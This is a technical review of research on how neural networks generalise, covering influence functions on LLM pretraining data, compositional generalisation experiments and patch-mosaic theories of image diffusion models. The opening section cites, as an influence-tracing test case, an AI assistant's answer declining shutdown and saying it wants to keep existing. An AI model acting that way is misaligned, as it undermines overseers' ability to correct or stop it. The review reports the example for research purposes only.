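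Influence was still very uneven. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But the scan covered millions of sequences, so the top 1% includes tens of thousands, which is hard to reconcile with copying from a handful of texts. Grosse and colleagues call this measure crude because it leaves out negative influences, and they suspect that the true concentration is higher.

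The kind of training text that most influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. In one test, the answer was an AI assistant declining to be shut down and saying it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings of words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise barely related to it. For the largest model, the most influential sequence came from a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Another answer contained the phrase "a race to the bottom". The most influential sequence for the smallest model was a passage about parody that used the same phrase. For the largest model, it was a passage about designing goals for a cleaning robot, which was much closer to the subject of the answer.

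These comparisons suggest that larger models share more between texts with a common theme and less between texts that merely have words in common. But the comparisons rely on people reading the top results, and Grosse and colleagues set aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because many of these looked irrelevant. The published examples may therefore look more relevant than the full rankings would. The AI assistant's answers also came from a larger model that was fine-tuned, or trained further, to act as an assistant, while the influence estimates are for smaller models without that extra training.

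But they also found that a training sequence had a significant influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. So a sentence that names a country and then its capital should help a model name the capital, but a sentence that names the capital first should hardly help. A network that had learned the fact as a relation between two places could use either sentence. Even the larger models seem to have learned some things as sequences of words in a fixed order.

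### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to compare questions that require a fact with questions that require a calculation. The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 reasoning questions. The researchers then ranked 5 million documents from the training data, containing about 2.5 billion tokens in total, by their influence on each answer.

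Half of the reasoning questions involved finding the slope of a line between two points, and both models were given the same ones. The smaller model's other reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, while the larger model had to solve linear equations. Ruis and colleagues chose types of reasoning problem on which the models scored at least 80%, and had the models write out their steps. They chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

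If a model solves slope problems with a general procedure, a document that helps with one slope problem should help with others too. To test this, Ruis and colleagues compared the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. Scores for reasoning questions of the same type were positively correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task, most strongly for slopes in the larger model. Scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated, as were scores for different types of reasoning. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning also showed mostly no correlation. However, some of the correlation between reasoning questions seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

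They then searched for each question's answer in its 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%). They used another language model to help with the search and checked its results by hand.

| Matter found in the most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question (top 500) | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| Answer to a reasoning question (top 500) | found twice | never found |
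| Method for calculating a slope (top 100) | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

In both cases where they found the answer to a reasoning question, the steps were in separate documents. The larger model's figure for factual questions was probably lower because its questions were more obscure, such as what year a particular library opened.

For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the data did contain the answer to at least one step, which a search of part of the collection found in documents outside the top 500. Many of the top documents instead showed how to do the calculation. For slopes, Ruis and colleagues found 7 different documents with code for the method and 13 with the equation. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites with a lot of programming and mathematics, were about ten times as common in the top rankings as in the data overall.

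This is some of the best evidence that language models apply procedures learned from other cases. If the models were retrieving stored calculations, they should have depended on documents with the same numbers, but they depended more on documents with the same method. The finding also fits the recombination account, since a written procedure is a fragment that the model can combine with new numbers.

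The evidence on how many documents matter is less clear. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the amount of information in the answer so they could compare short answers with long ones. Individual documents then usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, and total influence varied less from question to question. But in the larger model, the top documents supplied a bigger share of the total for reasoning. Suppose the top documents supply 3 of a total influence of 10 for a factual answer, and 1.6 of 4 for a reasoning answer. The reasoning answer's top documents have less influence, but their share of the total is 40% rather than 30%. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the difference may be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated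 reasoning question was unrelated to that question.

### What a low score can mean

A small influence doesn't always mean that a model has learned a rule. Influence scores, like counterfactual scores, can be low for a stored fact, such as "7 × 3 = 21", if the training data contain many copies of it. The loss gradient also shrinks as the model gets better at predicting a text, so a text that was important early in training can end up with a low score. Ruis and colleagues divided the scores by the size of each document's gradient before searching for answers, which should reduce this problem in the search but not in their comparison of total influence. Duplication could therefore explain part of the low influence per document, but it doesn't so easily explain why documents about methods ranked so high.

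Another limitation is that Ruis and colleagues calculated influence for only a sample of the training set, because using all of it would have taken too much computation. The models could therefore have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and the correlations were strong. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare documents for subtracting and multiplying small numbers. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are evidence and not proof, and that a model may still retrieve an answer if it occurs often enough in the training data.

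The estimates also leave out parts of the model and its training. They cover only the feed-forward layers and treat attention as fixed. The models that wrote the answers had been fine-tuned, but the rankings include only documents from the earlier training. In a separate check on a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights, removing the most influential examples and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing random examples did, so the scores do identify useful data, at least in fine-tuning. The models and problems were modest by current standards, and the study doesn't show how a model handles a long proof or a large program.

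### Do the scores measure content or format?

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether similar gradients mean similar tasks. They took five sets of questions, on subjects such as trivia, school mathematics and computer code, and wrote each in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. They then compared the gradients for each pair of these versions, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The score was about 0.4 for different tasks with the same kind of answer format, and about 0 for the same questions with different kinds of format. This held for eight models from four families.

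If influence scores work in the same way, the correlations that Ruis and colleagues found could arise partly because all slope answers look alike. But Kim and colleagues used plain gradient similarity, without correcting for curvature, and included only the final answer in the gradient. Ruis and colleagues included all the reasoning steps, and the results on their control questions are also evidence against an explanation based on appearance alone. Kim and colleagues say they measured something different from the influence of training documents on a model's answers. One could settle whether appearance explains the correlations by writing the same slope problems in several formats and checking whether the same documents still rank highest.

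Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by retraining. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that contained a chosen fact or grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself". If a model lost an ability when those sentences were missing, an accurate influence method should rank them highly for the model trained on everything. They tried three ways of approximating the curvature. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the chosen fact or pattern. How often they did depended on the model's size, the method and what the researchers had removed.

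That supports using influence rankings as a rough guide, but not treating a high score as proof that a document taught the model a particular thing. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which an ordinary word search was more reliable than an influence method at finding documents that state a fact. The influence method may be at fault, or the documents that help a model recall a fact may not always be the ones that state it. Sindlinger and colleagues review retraining experiments that give some support to the second explanation. Removing mentions of people and places makes models worse at learning facts about them, but models can sometimes recall a fact even when its two parts never appear together in the training data, apparently by drawing on related facts or on which answers are common.

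Other researchers are changing what they measure. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards and slightly away from a text it has generated, then check which training examples it now predicts better or worse. They still call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem". *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a language model's internal circuits, rather than its answers, to training data, then changes that data to see whether the circuits form differently. This addresses a weakness that Grosse and colleagues identified, which is that influence on a finished answer may reveal little about how the circuit behind it developed.

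Researchers can also test this without influence estimates, by removing every direct example of a pattern from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days". Their models still learned to handle such phrases, with the help of related constructions that remained in the data. But when Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training data, models learned how to use a word only from sentences that showed the relevant pattern directly, and failed when they had to infer it from other sentences with the same word. The results may differ because the training data contain more related evidence about a common adjective, which appears in thousands of other phrases, than about an invented word, which appears in only a few.

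## Can networks combine pieces that they learned separately?

Someone who learns a new verb can immediately use it in sentences they have never heard. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this ability requires a system that can put any familiar part into any familiar structure, and that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees that it can do this. A network learns statistical regularities, so it might handle "jump" in some sentences and "twice" in others but still fail on "jump twice".

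### From a toy language to SCAN

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy language for testing whether a speaker combines pieces learned separately. It has 10 names and 10 predicates, which make 100 sentences such as "Zoe runs". A speaker might know the 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them, or might have memorised 100 sentence meanings. Both kinds of speaker would use the 100 sentences in the same way. To tell them apart, the philosopher Gareth Evans suggested introducing a new name in a single sentence. Only a speaker who has the rule will then understand the new name with the other nine predicates.

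In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this with SCAN, a task in which a network translates simple commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In one version, the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of the other verbs, and the networks failed almost completely on commands like "jump twice". Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, cites several later tests in which performance dropped substantially when known words appeared in new contexts or in longer sentences than in training. *-CFQ* (2020), which used questions to a database, reports that new combinations stayed difficult at every size of training set, though more data kept helping.

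Lake and Baroni got a different result in 2023 by training a transformer on many small, program-generated tasks, each of which it had to work out from a few examples. In SCAN, a network can fit the training data perfectly by treating "jump" as a complete command. When the meanings of words change from task to task, a network can't rely on stored meanings, so training rewards it for combining whatever the examples provide. Researchers call this kind of training metalearning, or learning to learn. Russin and colleagues argue that training on large amounts of text may have a similar effect on language models, which can also learn tasks from a prompt.

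In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) object that a network could pass such a test by learning the whole range of tasks that the program can generate, without composing anything. In their own experiment, networks received a picture of a coloured shape and had to move it. Two shapes, two colours and two directions gave eight combinations. The training set contained a basic combination and the three that differed from it in one feature. On combinations that differed in two features, a transformer got about 40% of the pictures exactly right and two older types of network got at most 10%. On the combination that differed in all three, none of these networks got any pictures right.

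A network designed to copy whole rows and columns of pixels scored 100% on the same test but failed when the task was to rotate the shape. Its success therefore came from a design that suited one task. The standard networks also had very little to learn from. The second colour appeared in training with only one shape and one direction, so nothing in the data showed that colour and direction were independent.

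### Matching familiar steps

Large language models train on far more varied data, but they may still succeed only where the steps are familiar. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Faith and Fate* with long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They broke each problem into a graph of intermediate results. For 7 × 49, the steps are to multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6, multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and write 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

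"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became nearly perfect on withheld problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every intermediate result gave the same pattern. Continuing training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of 50,000 dollars, did not lead the model to grok multiplication.

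To find out what the model was relying on, the researchers checked how often the calculation behind each intermediate result appeared in the training data. These calculations were much more common for the test problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. This suggests that the model was matching parts of the problem to parts it had seen, but the evidence is only a correlation. A calculation may be common because it is simple, and a model with a general method would also get simple calculations right more often.

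The models' mistakes are better evidence. On multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the written steps, so the model had apparently found those answers in some other way. Some digits are easy to get without the whole calculation, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit is closely related to their first digits. Dziri and colleagues predicted these shortcuts by calculating how much information each part of the input gives about each part of the answer, and found that the models used them.

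Even a model that gets most steps right will often fail on long problems. If every step has to be correct and errors are independent, a model with accuracy p per step solves an n-step problem with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

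Both sides can cite the table. As Dziri and colleagues emphasise, a model with a fixed error rate per step will fail once a problem is long enough. But cutting that rate to a tenth lets the model solve problems about ten times as long, so a modest improvement on single steps can look like a sudden gain in reasoning.

The calculation also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Dziri and colleagues allow for recovery in a second version, where each step uses the result of the one before. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability ε, and a chain that has already gone wrong returns to the right value with probability c. The probability of being right after n steps is then at most

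sₙ = (1 − ε − c) sₙ₋₁ + c,

which settles at c/(c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, accuracy on long problems falls to about 9%. With the same ε and c = 9%, it never falls below 90%. They expect c to be tiny, because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. That is reasonable for a model that writes each step once and moves on, but a model that checks and corrects its work would have a much larger c. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as these were in 2023, when GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The arithmetic of errors still applies to newer models, but those scores don't.

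### Too many combinations to have seen

The argument that networks can combine separately learned skills rests on how many combinations are possible. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) combine scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow, with a statistical model of how text depends on skills. They conclude that competence at combinations of several skills appears at about the same scale as competence at the single skills. If a model had to see each combination separately, competence at larger combinations should appear only at much larger scales, because each combination is so rare. The theory deliberately leaves out how training produces the skills, so it doesn't explain how a network combines them.

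Arora, Goyal and others introduced a test called Skill-Mix in 2023. A model must write a few sentences on a given topic that show k skills picked at random from a list, such as using a metaphor or a particular form of argument. The researchers reported that GPT-4 did reasonably well with k = 5, and argued that it could not have seen most of these combinations in training.

A rough count illustrates the argument. With 1,000 skills, there are about 500,000 possible pairs, all of which a large training set could easily include, but about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains 300 billion passages of 50 tokens. If each passage shows one set of five skills, the training data include at most 3.6% of the sets. If each set can also be combined with any of 100 topics, and each passage covers one topic, the data include at most 0.036% of the combinations.

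The result depends heavily on how many skills a passage shows. A passage with ten skills contains 252 sets of five, so 300 billion such passages would contain 76 trillion sets, counting repeats, which is about nine times the number of possible sets. Many sets would still be missing, because real text repeats common combinations and leaves out strange ones, but counting alone can no longer prove this. The argument is safer for larger sets. There are about 190,000 trillion possible sets of seven skills, and even the ten-skill passages could include only about 0.02% of them.

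The count and the multiplication results are compatible because the tasks are different. In Skill-Mix, a model can often show two skills in separate sentences, and many texts would be acceptable. In multiplication, each step needs the exact result of an earlier one, and only one final answer is right. A model could therefore be good at placing familiar pieces side by side but poor at using the output of one as the input to another.

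### Two facts in a row, or side by side

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found this difference inside small transformers. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model must combine two facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can do this without writing down the intermediate step, "Michelle".

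They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained the network on all 40,000 facts. For 95% of the facts, the training data also included many of the conclusions that follow from combining two of them. The in-distribution test used conclusions from these facts that were left out of training. The out-of-distribution test used conclusions from combining facts in the remaining 5%, which appeared in training only individually.

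The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it had answered at most 9.2% of the in-distribution test correctly. It was almost perfect on that test after about 50 times as many steps, so this was another case of grokking. It never improved on the out-of-distribution test, even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the reason by replacing parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a different question and checking whether the answer changed. Of the network's eight layers, the first five use "Barack" and "wife" to find Michelle, and the last three use "Michelle" and "born in" to find the year. Information passes through the layers in one direction only, so the last three layers can't go back to facts stored in the first five and need their own copy. Training rewards making that copy only if a fact serves as the second step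 of some training conclusion. The 5% never did, so the network learned them only in the first five layers.

When the task was to compare two entities, for example by age, the network passed both tests. Its lower layers looked up the two ages at the same time, and its upper layers compared them. One stored copy of each fact was enough, so the network could use facts that had never been part of a training comparison. In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' values and included only comparisons between those entities and others. The network still compared the entities correctly 99.3% of the time, and had inferred most of the missing values.

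Wang and colleagues also found that the out-of-distribution result for two-step facts improved when layers shared weights, which makes the same stored facts available at both steps. This supports their explanation and suggests that the failure comes from the standard transformer design, not from neural networks in general.

The efficiency theory of grokking explains why the network eventually uses the general circuit instead of memorising. If the training data contain nine two-step conclusions for each fact those conclusions use, memorising everything means storing about 382,000 items, while the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of 40,000 facts. The saving grows with the number of conclusions per fact, and with 18 per fact the network generalised almost as fast as it fitted its training data.

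However, simply adding entities made no difference, which appears to contradict the idea of a critical dataset size. The results differ because a larger training set in modular addition gives only the memorising circuit more to store, while each new entity in Wang and colleagues' data brings new facts that both circuits have to store.

### How much evidence a substitution needs

A network that answers two-step questions needs some reason to treat different first steps as equivalent. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes exactly which questions this equivalence lets it answer. Suppose Ann's mother and Bob's teacher are the same person. The training data don't include this fact directly, but they give the same birthplace for both phrases. If they also give the employer of Ann's mother, a network can replace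 one phrase with the other and answer a question about the employer of Bob's teacher.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they lead to the same output in at least k shared contexts and never lead to different outputs in a shared context. In the example, birthplace is one shared context, so k = 1. An unseen input is within "coverage" if a chain of substitutions between equivalent fragments connects it to a training example. They define pattern matching as generalisation by these substitutions, so it can't go beyond coverage. Coverage depends only on the data, so one can work out before training which questions pattern matching could answer.

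The experiments used two-step tasks with randomly generated answers, which removed any other regularity. In one task with 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples brought every in-distribution test question within coverage for k = 1, but this wasn't enough for the network to learn them all. With 10,000 examples, it learned questions with many shared contexts much sooner than questions with few, and it never did better than guessing on questions outside coverage. This suggests why rare combinations can be difficult even when a network has seen all their parts: little in the data shows which substitutions are safe.

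If a learner needs k shared contexts and there are n symbols, the number of training examples it needs grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

For k = 2, the predicted exponent is 2.25, and the measured value was 2.26. Doubling the number of symbols therefore requires about 4.8 times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. With 50 symbols, the network needed to see about 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps, or about a third. Making the model about 20 times larger left the exponent almost unchanged.

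For three-step questions, training the model to write each intermediate result before the final answer lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols required about 3.4 times as much data instead of 6. The amount of data needed then grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps, because each task had become a series of single steps.

Written steps didn't fully solve one kind of problem, in which an input is used twice. Answering "Is Ann's mother older than Ann?" requires using Ann once to find her mother and again to compare their ages. Even if Ann's mother is also Bob's teacher, the two descriptions aren't interchangeable, because one question compares her with Ann and the other with Bob. Without written steps, networks trained on such a task formed a separate internal version of each intermediate result for each input. They reached 96%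 accuracy only after 36,000 passes through almost all the possible combinations.

Coverage limits only one of the ways that networks can generalise. Chang and colleagues name two others: using a property of the function, such as the fact that a sum is the same in either order, and applying one operation at several positions. They deliberately excluded both from their random tasks, but natural data usually offer plenty of opportunities for either. Their account still fits the finding from influence functions that word order matters so much, because seeing "B is a parent of A" gives a pattern matcher no evidence about how to complete "A is a child of".

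### More pieces, not just more data

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that networks with no special design can learn to combine pieces if training includes enough different tasks. They built each task by adding together K of M modules to make a small network. Another network received a description of the task and an input, and had to give the small network's output directly. They withheld some tasks from training, and in some experiments nearly all of them.

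Networks did better on the withheld tasks as the number of tasks grew, and the number needed in training rose more slowly than the total. Larger networks also did better, given enough data. One would expect the opposite if they used their extra capacity to memorise the training tasks.

They explain this by comparing the sizes of the two solutions. With K = 5, there are about 75 million ways to choose five modules from 100 and 2.5 billion ways to choose five from 200, so a network that stored every task would need room for about 34 times as many. They prove that a general solution exists in which the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the number of modules, so doubling the modules would require about twice as many neurons. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find this solution, but the experiments suggest that it often does, as one would expect from a bias towards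 simple functions.

The choice of training tasks mattered as much as their number. Networks failed if a module was missing from training, or if one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. Performance didn't suffer when a few modules were much more common than the others, but it fell when a few were very rare. When a network succeeded, Redhardt and colleagues could apply a simple linear formula to its internal activity to identify the modules it was combining. They usually couldn't do this for networks that failed.

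Research on images and robots also suggests that varied training data helps networks combine what they have learned. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) conclude from controlled experiments that vision models learn to combine concepts because their data is diverse, not simply because there is more of it. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned a third of the possible verb-adjective-noun commands from each of two vocabularies. It succeeded on 85.1% of the remaining commands with the larger vocabulary, which allowed 180 commands, but on only 29% with the smaller one, which allowed 48. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

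This helps explain why some earlier studies found that scale didn't help. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes work by Qiu and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models of different sizes to turn sentences into formal queries. On new combinations, larger models usually did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Making a model larger doesn't add combinations to its training data, and in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, size helped when the data already included enough of them.

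### When a new combination is not really new

Some successes on unseen combinations have a simpler explanation. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of six letters. One function sorted the letters, another kept only the vowels, and a third returned the most frequent letter. They tested the models on sequences missing from the training data. Some models gave only the final answer, while others also wrote every intermediate string.

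The models that gave only the final answer got 70 to 100% right in some settings and nothing right in others. Pruthi and colleagues found that these models succeeded mainly when a test sequence computed the same function as a training sequence. For example, sorting the letters and then taking the most frequent one gives the same result as doing these steps in reverse order, because a single letter is already sorted. Adding steps that do nothing also creates a new sequence without changing the function, and some researchers had used such steps to make all their sequences the same length.

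To test the explanation, the researchers split the data so that no test sequence gave the same output as any training sequence on more than about 1% of inputs. Accuracy was then about 4%, compared with 70% when every test sequence had a partial match in training. Accuracy rose to 28% when they allowed matches on up to half of the inputs, and to 84% when they allowed up to 95%. A model could in principle score 28% or 84% in these tests by reusing the most similar function it had learned, so neither result is evidence that it combined separately learned pieces.

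Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, behaved similarly when it had to predict the output of computer programs. It improved substantially if its extra training included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly otherwise. Real programs differ in many ways at once, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that including these equivalent programs is the only reason for the difference in improvement.

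The clearest failure came with functions that replaced each letter according to a random code. Two such codes applied in a row almost always make a new one, so there were no equivalent sequences to reuse. When the models didn't write out intermediate steps, they got 0% of the new sequences right, even with only two codes. Redhardt and colleagues added their modules together, while here the second code needs the output of the first, which may explain why their networks could succeed when answering directly. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between comparing two facts and chaining them.

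Chained steps did work in the in-distribution tests by Wang and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues. Greater variety probably explains much of the difference from the test by Pruthi and colleagues, which used only six codes. If a pair of codes is missing from training, two fragments can share at most five other contexts, which is weak evidence for treating them as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues also stopped training once the error levelled off, while Wang and colleagues' network needed about 50 times as many steps to learn to chain as it did to fit its training data.

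The models that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, even with random codes. In Dziri and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3 wrote out its steps and still failed, but they tested it on larger problems than it had trained on. When Pruthi and colleagues changed the number of functions in a sequence, their step-by-step models also did well only near the training length. Accuracy fell steadily as functions appeared in positions where they had been rare in training, so these models had partly tied each step to its position in the sequence.

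## Are a generator's new images assembled from patches of training images?

Image generators are useful for studying recombination because researchers can write down exactly what a generator would produce if its training succeeded perfectly. It would produce only copies of its training images. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step.

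### Why perfect training would give only copies

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a training image x₀ and adds random noise to every pixel:

x = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) ε,

where ε is the noise and α runs from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy image x and has to predict the clean one, and the loss is the squared error of its prediction. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise, moves every pixel slightly towards the network's prediction, and repeats this until no noise is left.

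Many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each is to be the source. In training, the only possible sources are the training images xᵢ. The best possible network therefore computes

prediction = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − √α xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − α)),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two images. This is a comparison with stored examples, like kernel regression. Suppose that each image is a single pixel, that the two training images are −1 (black) and +1 (white), and that the noisy pixel is at 0.2. Ignoring the factor √α, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives white a weight of 0.6 and black 0.4, so the prediction is a grey of about 0.2. When the noise has fallen to 0.2, white has a weight of more than 99.99%. The pixel moves towards white, which raises white's weight further,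 and it ends at exactly +1. Photographs have thousands of pixels, which makes them much easier to tell apart, so one training image takes over very early.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality must come from the network's failure to reach this optimum. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E did reproduce part of their training data. But the failure usually produces sensible new images rather than rubbish, and a theory has to explain why.

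### The patch mosaic

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation starts from the design of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. This restricts them in two ways. Each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby input pixels, and the network applies the same calculation at every position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best prediction that is possible under both restrictions. It has the same form as before, but each pixel now gets its own weighted average, over patches instead of whole images:

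prediction for a pixel = Σ wₚ × (centre of patch p), with wₚ proportional to exp(−‖window − √α p‖² / 2(1 − α)).

The sum covers every patch at every position in every training image. Because the network uses small windows and treats all positions alike, it can place any of these patches anywhere in a new image. If it used the whole image instead of small windows, it could produce only shifted copies of its training images. If it used small windows but treated positions differently, it could combine patches from different images, but each patch would have to stay in its original position.

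Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the finished image equals the centre pixel of the training patch that best matches the window around it. Windows overlap, so neighbouring patches have to fit together reasonably well. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of 3 × 3 pixels. A perfectly trained generator would produce only these two images. But the two restrictions allow any image in which every pixel is black or white and matches the majority of its window. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide qualify, because each window then contains at least six pixels of the centre's colour. If the image wraps round at the edges, there are 44 such striped patterns on an image 8 pixels wide and about 4.9 million on one 32 pixels wide, not counting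 other shapes.

### How well the formula predicts real networks

The formula needs a window size, which Kamb and Ganguli measured in trained networks. The window starts large and shrinks to 3 × 3 pixels by the end of the generating process. They then gave the formula and each network the same starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel, for 100 images per network. An r² of 1 would be a perfect match. The U-Net in the table is a convolutional network that shrinks an image to process its large structures and then enlarges it again. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and CelebA contains pictures of faces.

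| Network | Training images | Median r², patch formula | Median r², perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | CelebA | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

These results are impressive for a formula that has no trained weights and has to predict individual images that look like nothing in the training set. It even predicts some of the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes produce trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often produces the same extra leg or sleeve from the same noise. Late in the process the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image turns into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

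The formula fits the U-Net trained on CelebA faces less well, with an r² of 0.85. This rises to 0.90 if the formula takes patches only from the same position in the training images. The ResNet's window can't exceed 17 × 17 pixels, but this U-Net can use the whole 32 × 32 image, including its edges, so it can determine where each pixel is. Position is useful for CelebA because eyes and mouths are always in similar places.

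The theory works least well for networks with attention, which relates distant parts of an image and so violates the assumption of small windows. The formula still predicts much of these networks' output, but they often turn part of the mosaic into a recognisable object and smooth the background around it. Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of this step, although many widely used generators have attention layers.

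The theory also can't predict the window size. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on the patch formula, requires it as an input too.

### Small windows without a convolutional design

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that image generators rely on small windows of nearby pixels because of the photographs they are trained on, not because of the network's design. Transformers can also generate new images, although nothing in their design restricts them to nearby pixels. When Lukoianov and colleagues measured which input pixels affected an output pixel, a transformer and a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10 showed similar patterns.

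The patterns also resembled those of the Wiener filter, the best denoiser among those that compute each output pixel as a fixed weighted sum of the input pixels. This filter breaks an image down into components, such as overall brightness or a gradual change from left to right. If a component has variance λ² across the dataset and the noise has variance σ², the filter keeps a fraction λ²/(λ² + σ²) of it. With σ² = 1, it keeps 99% of a component with variance 100 and 1% of a component with variance 0.01. In varied photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the filter cleans up a pixel mainly by using its neighbours. It needs fewer neighbours as the noise falls, so the window shrinks. A dataset of centred portraits gives a different pattern, in which the output around one eye can depend on pixels around the other.

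In their most convincing experiment, they changed only the data, adding a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net. The pixels of the W in each image share a shift in colour, so each helps predict the others. At low noise levels, the area that influenced the U-Net's output took the shape of a W. A convolutional network can therefore learn to use distant pixels when the data make them useful.

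Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the square windows in the patch formula with the pixels that the Wiener filter relies on, which they calculated from the training images alone. They also dropped the rule that patches can move, because it didn't improve the results. They compared the formulas with a U-Net without attention and with a second copy of that U-Net trained from different starting weights.

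| Prediction | Average r², CIFAR-10 | Average r², CelebA-HQ faces | Average r², MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect training | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Patch formula with square windows | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Formula with windows from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

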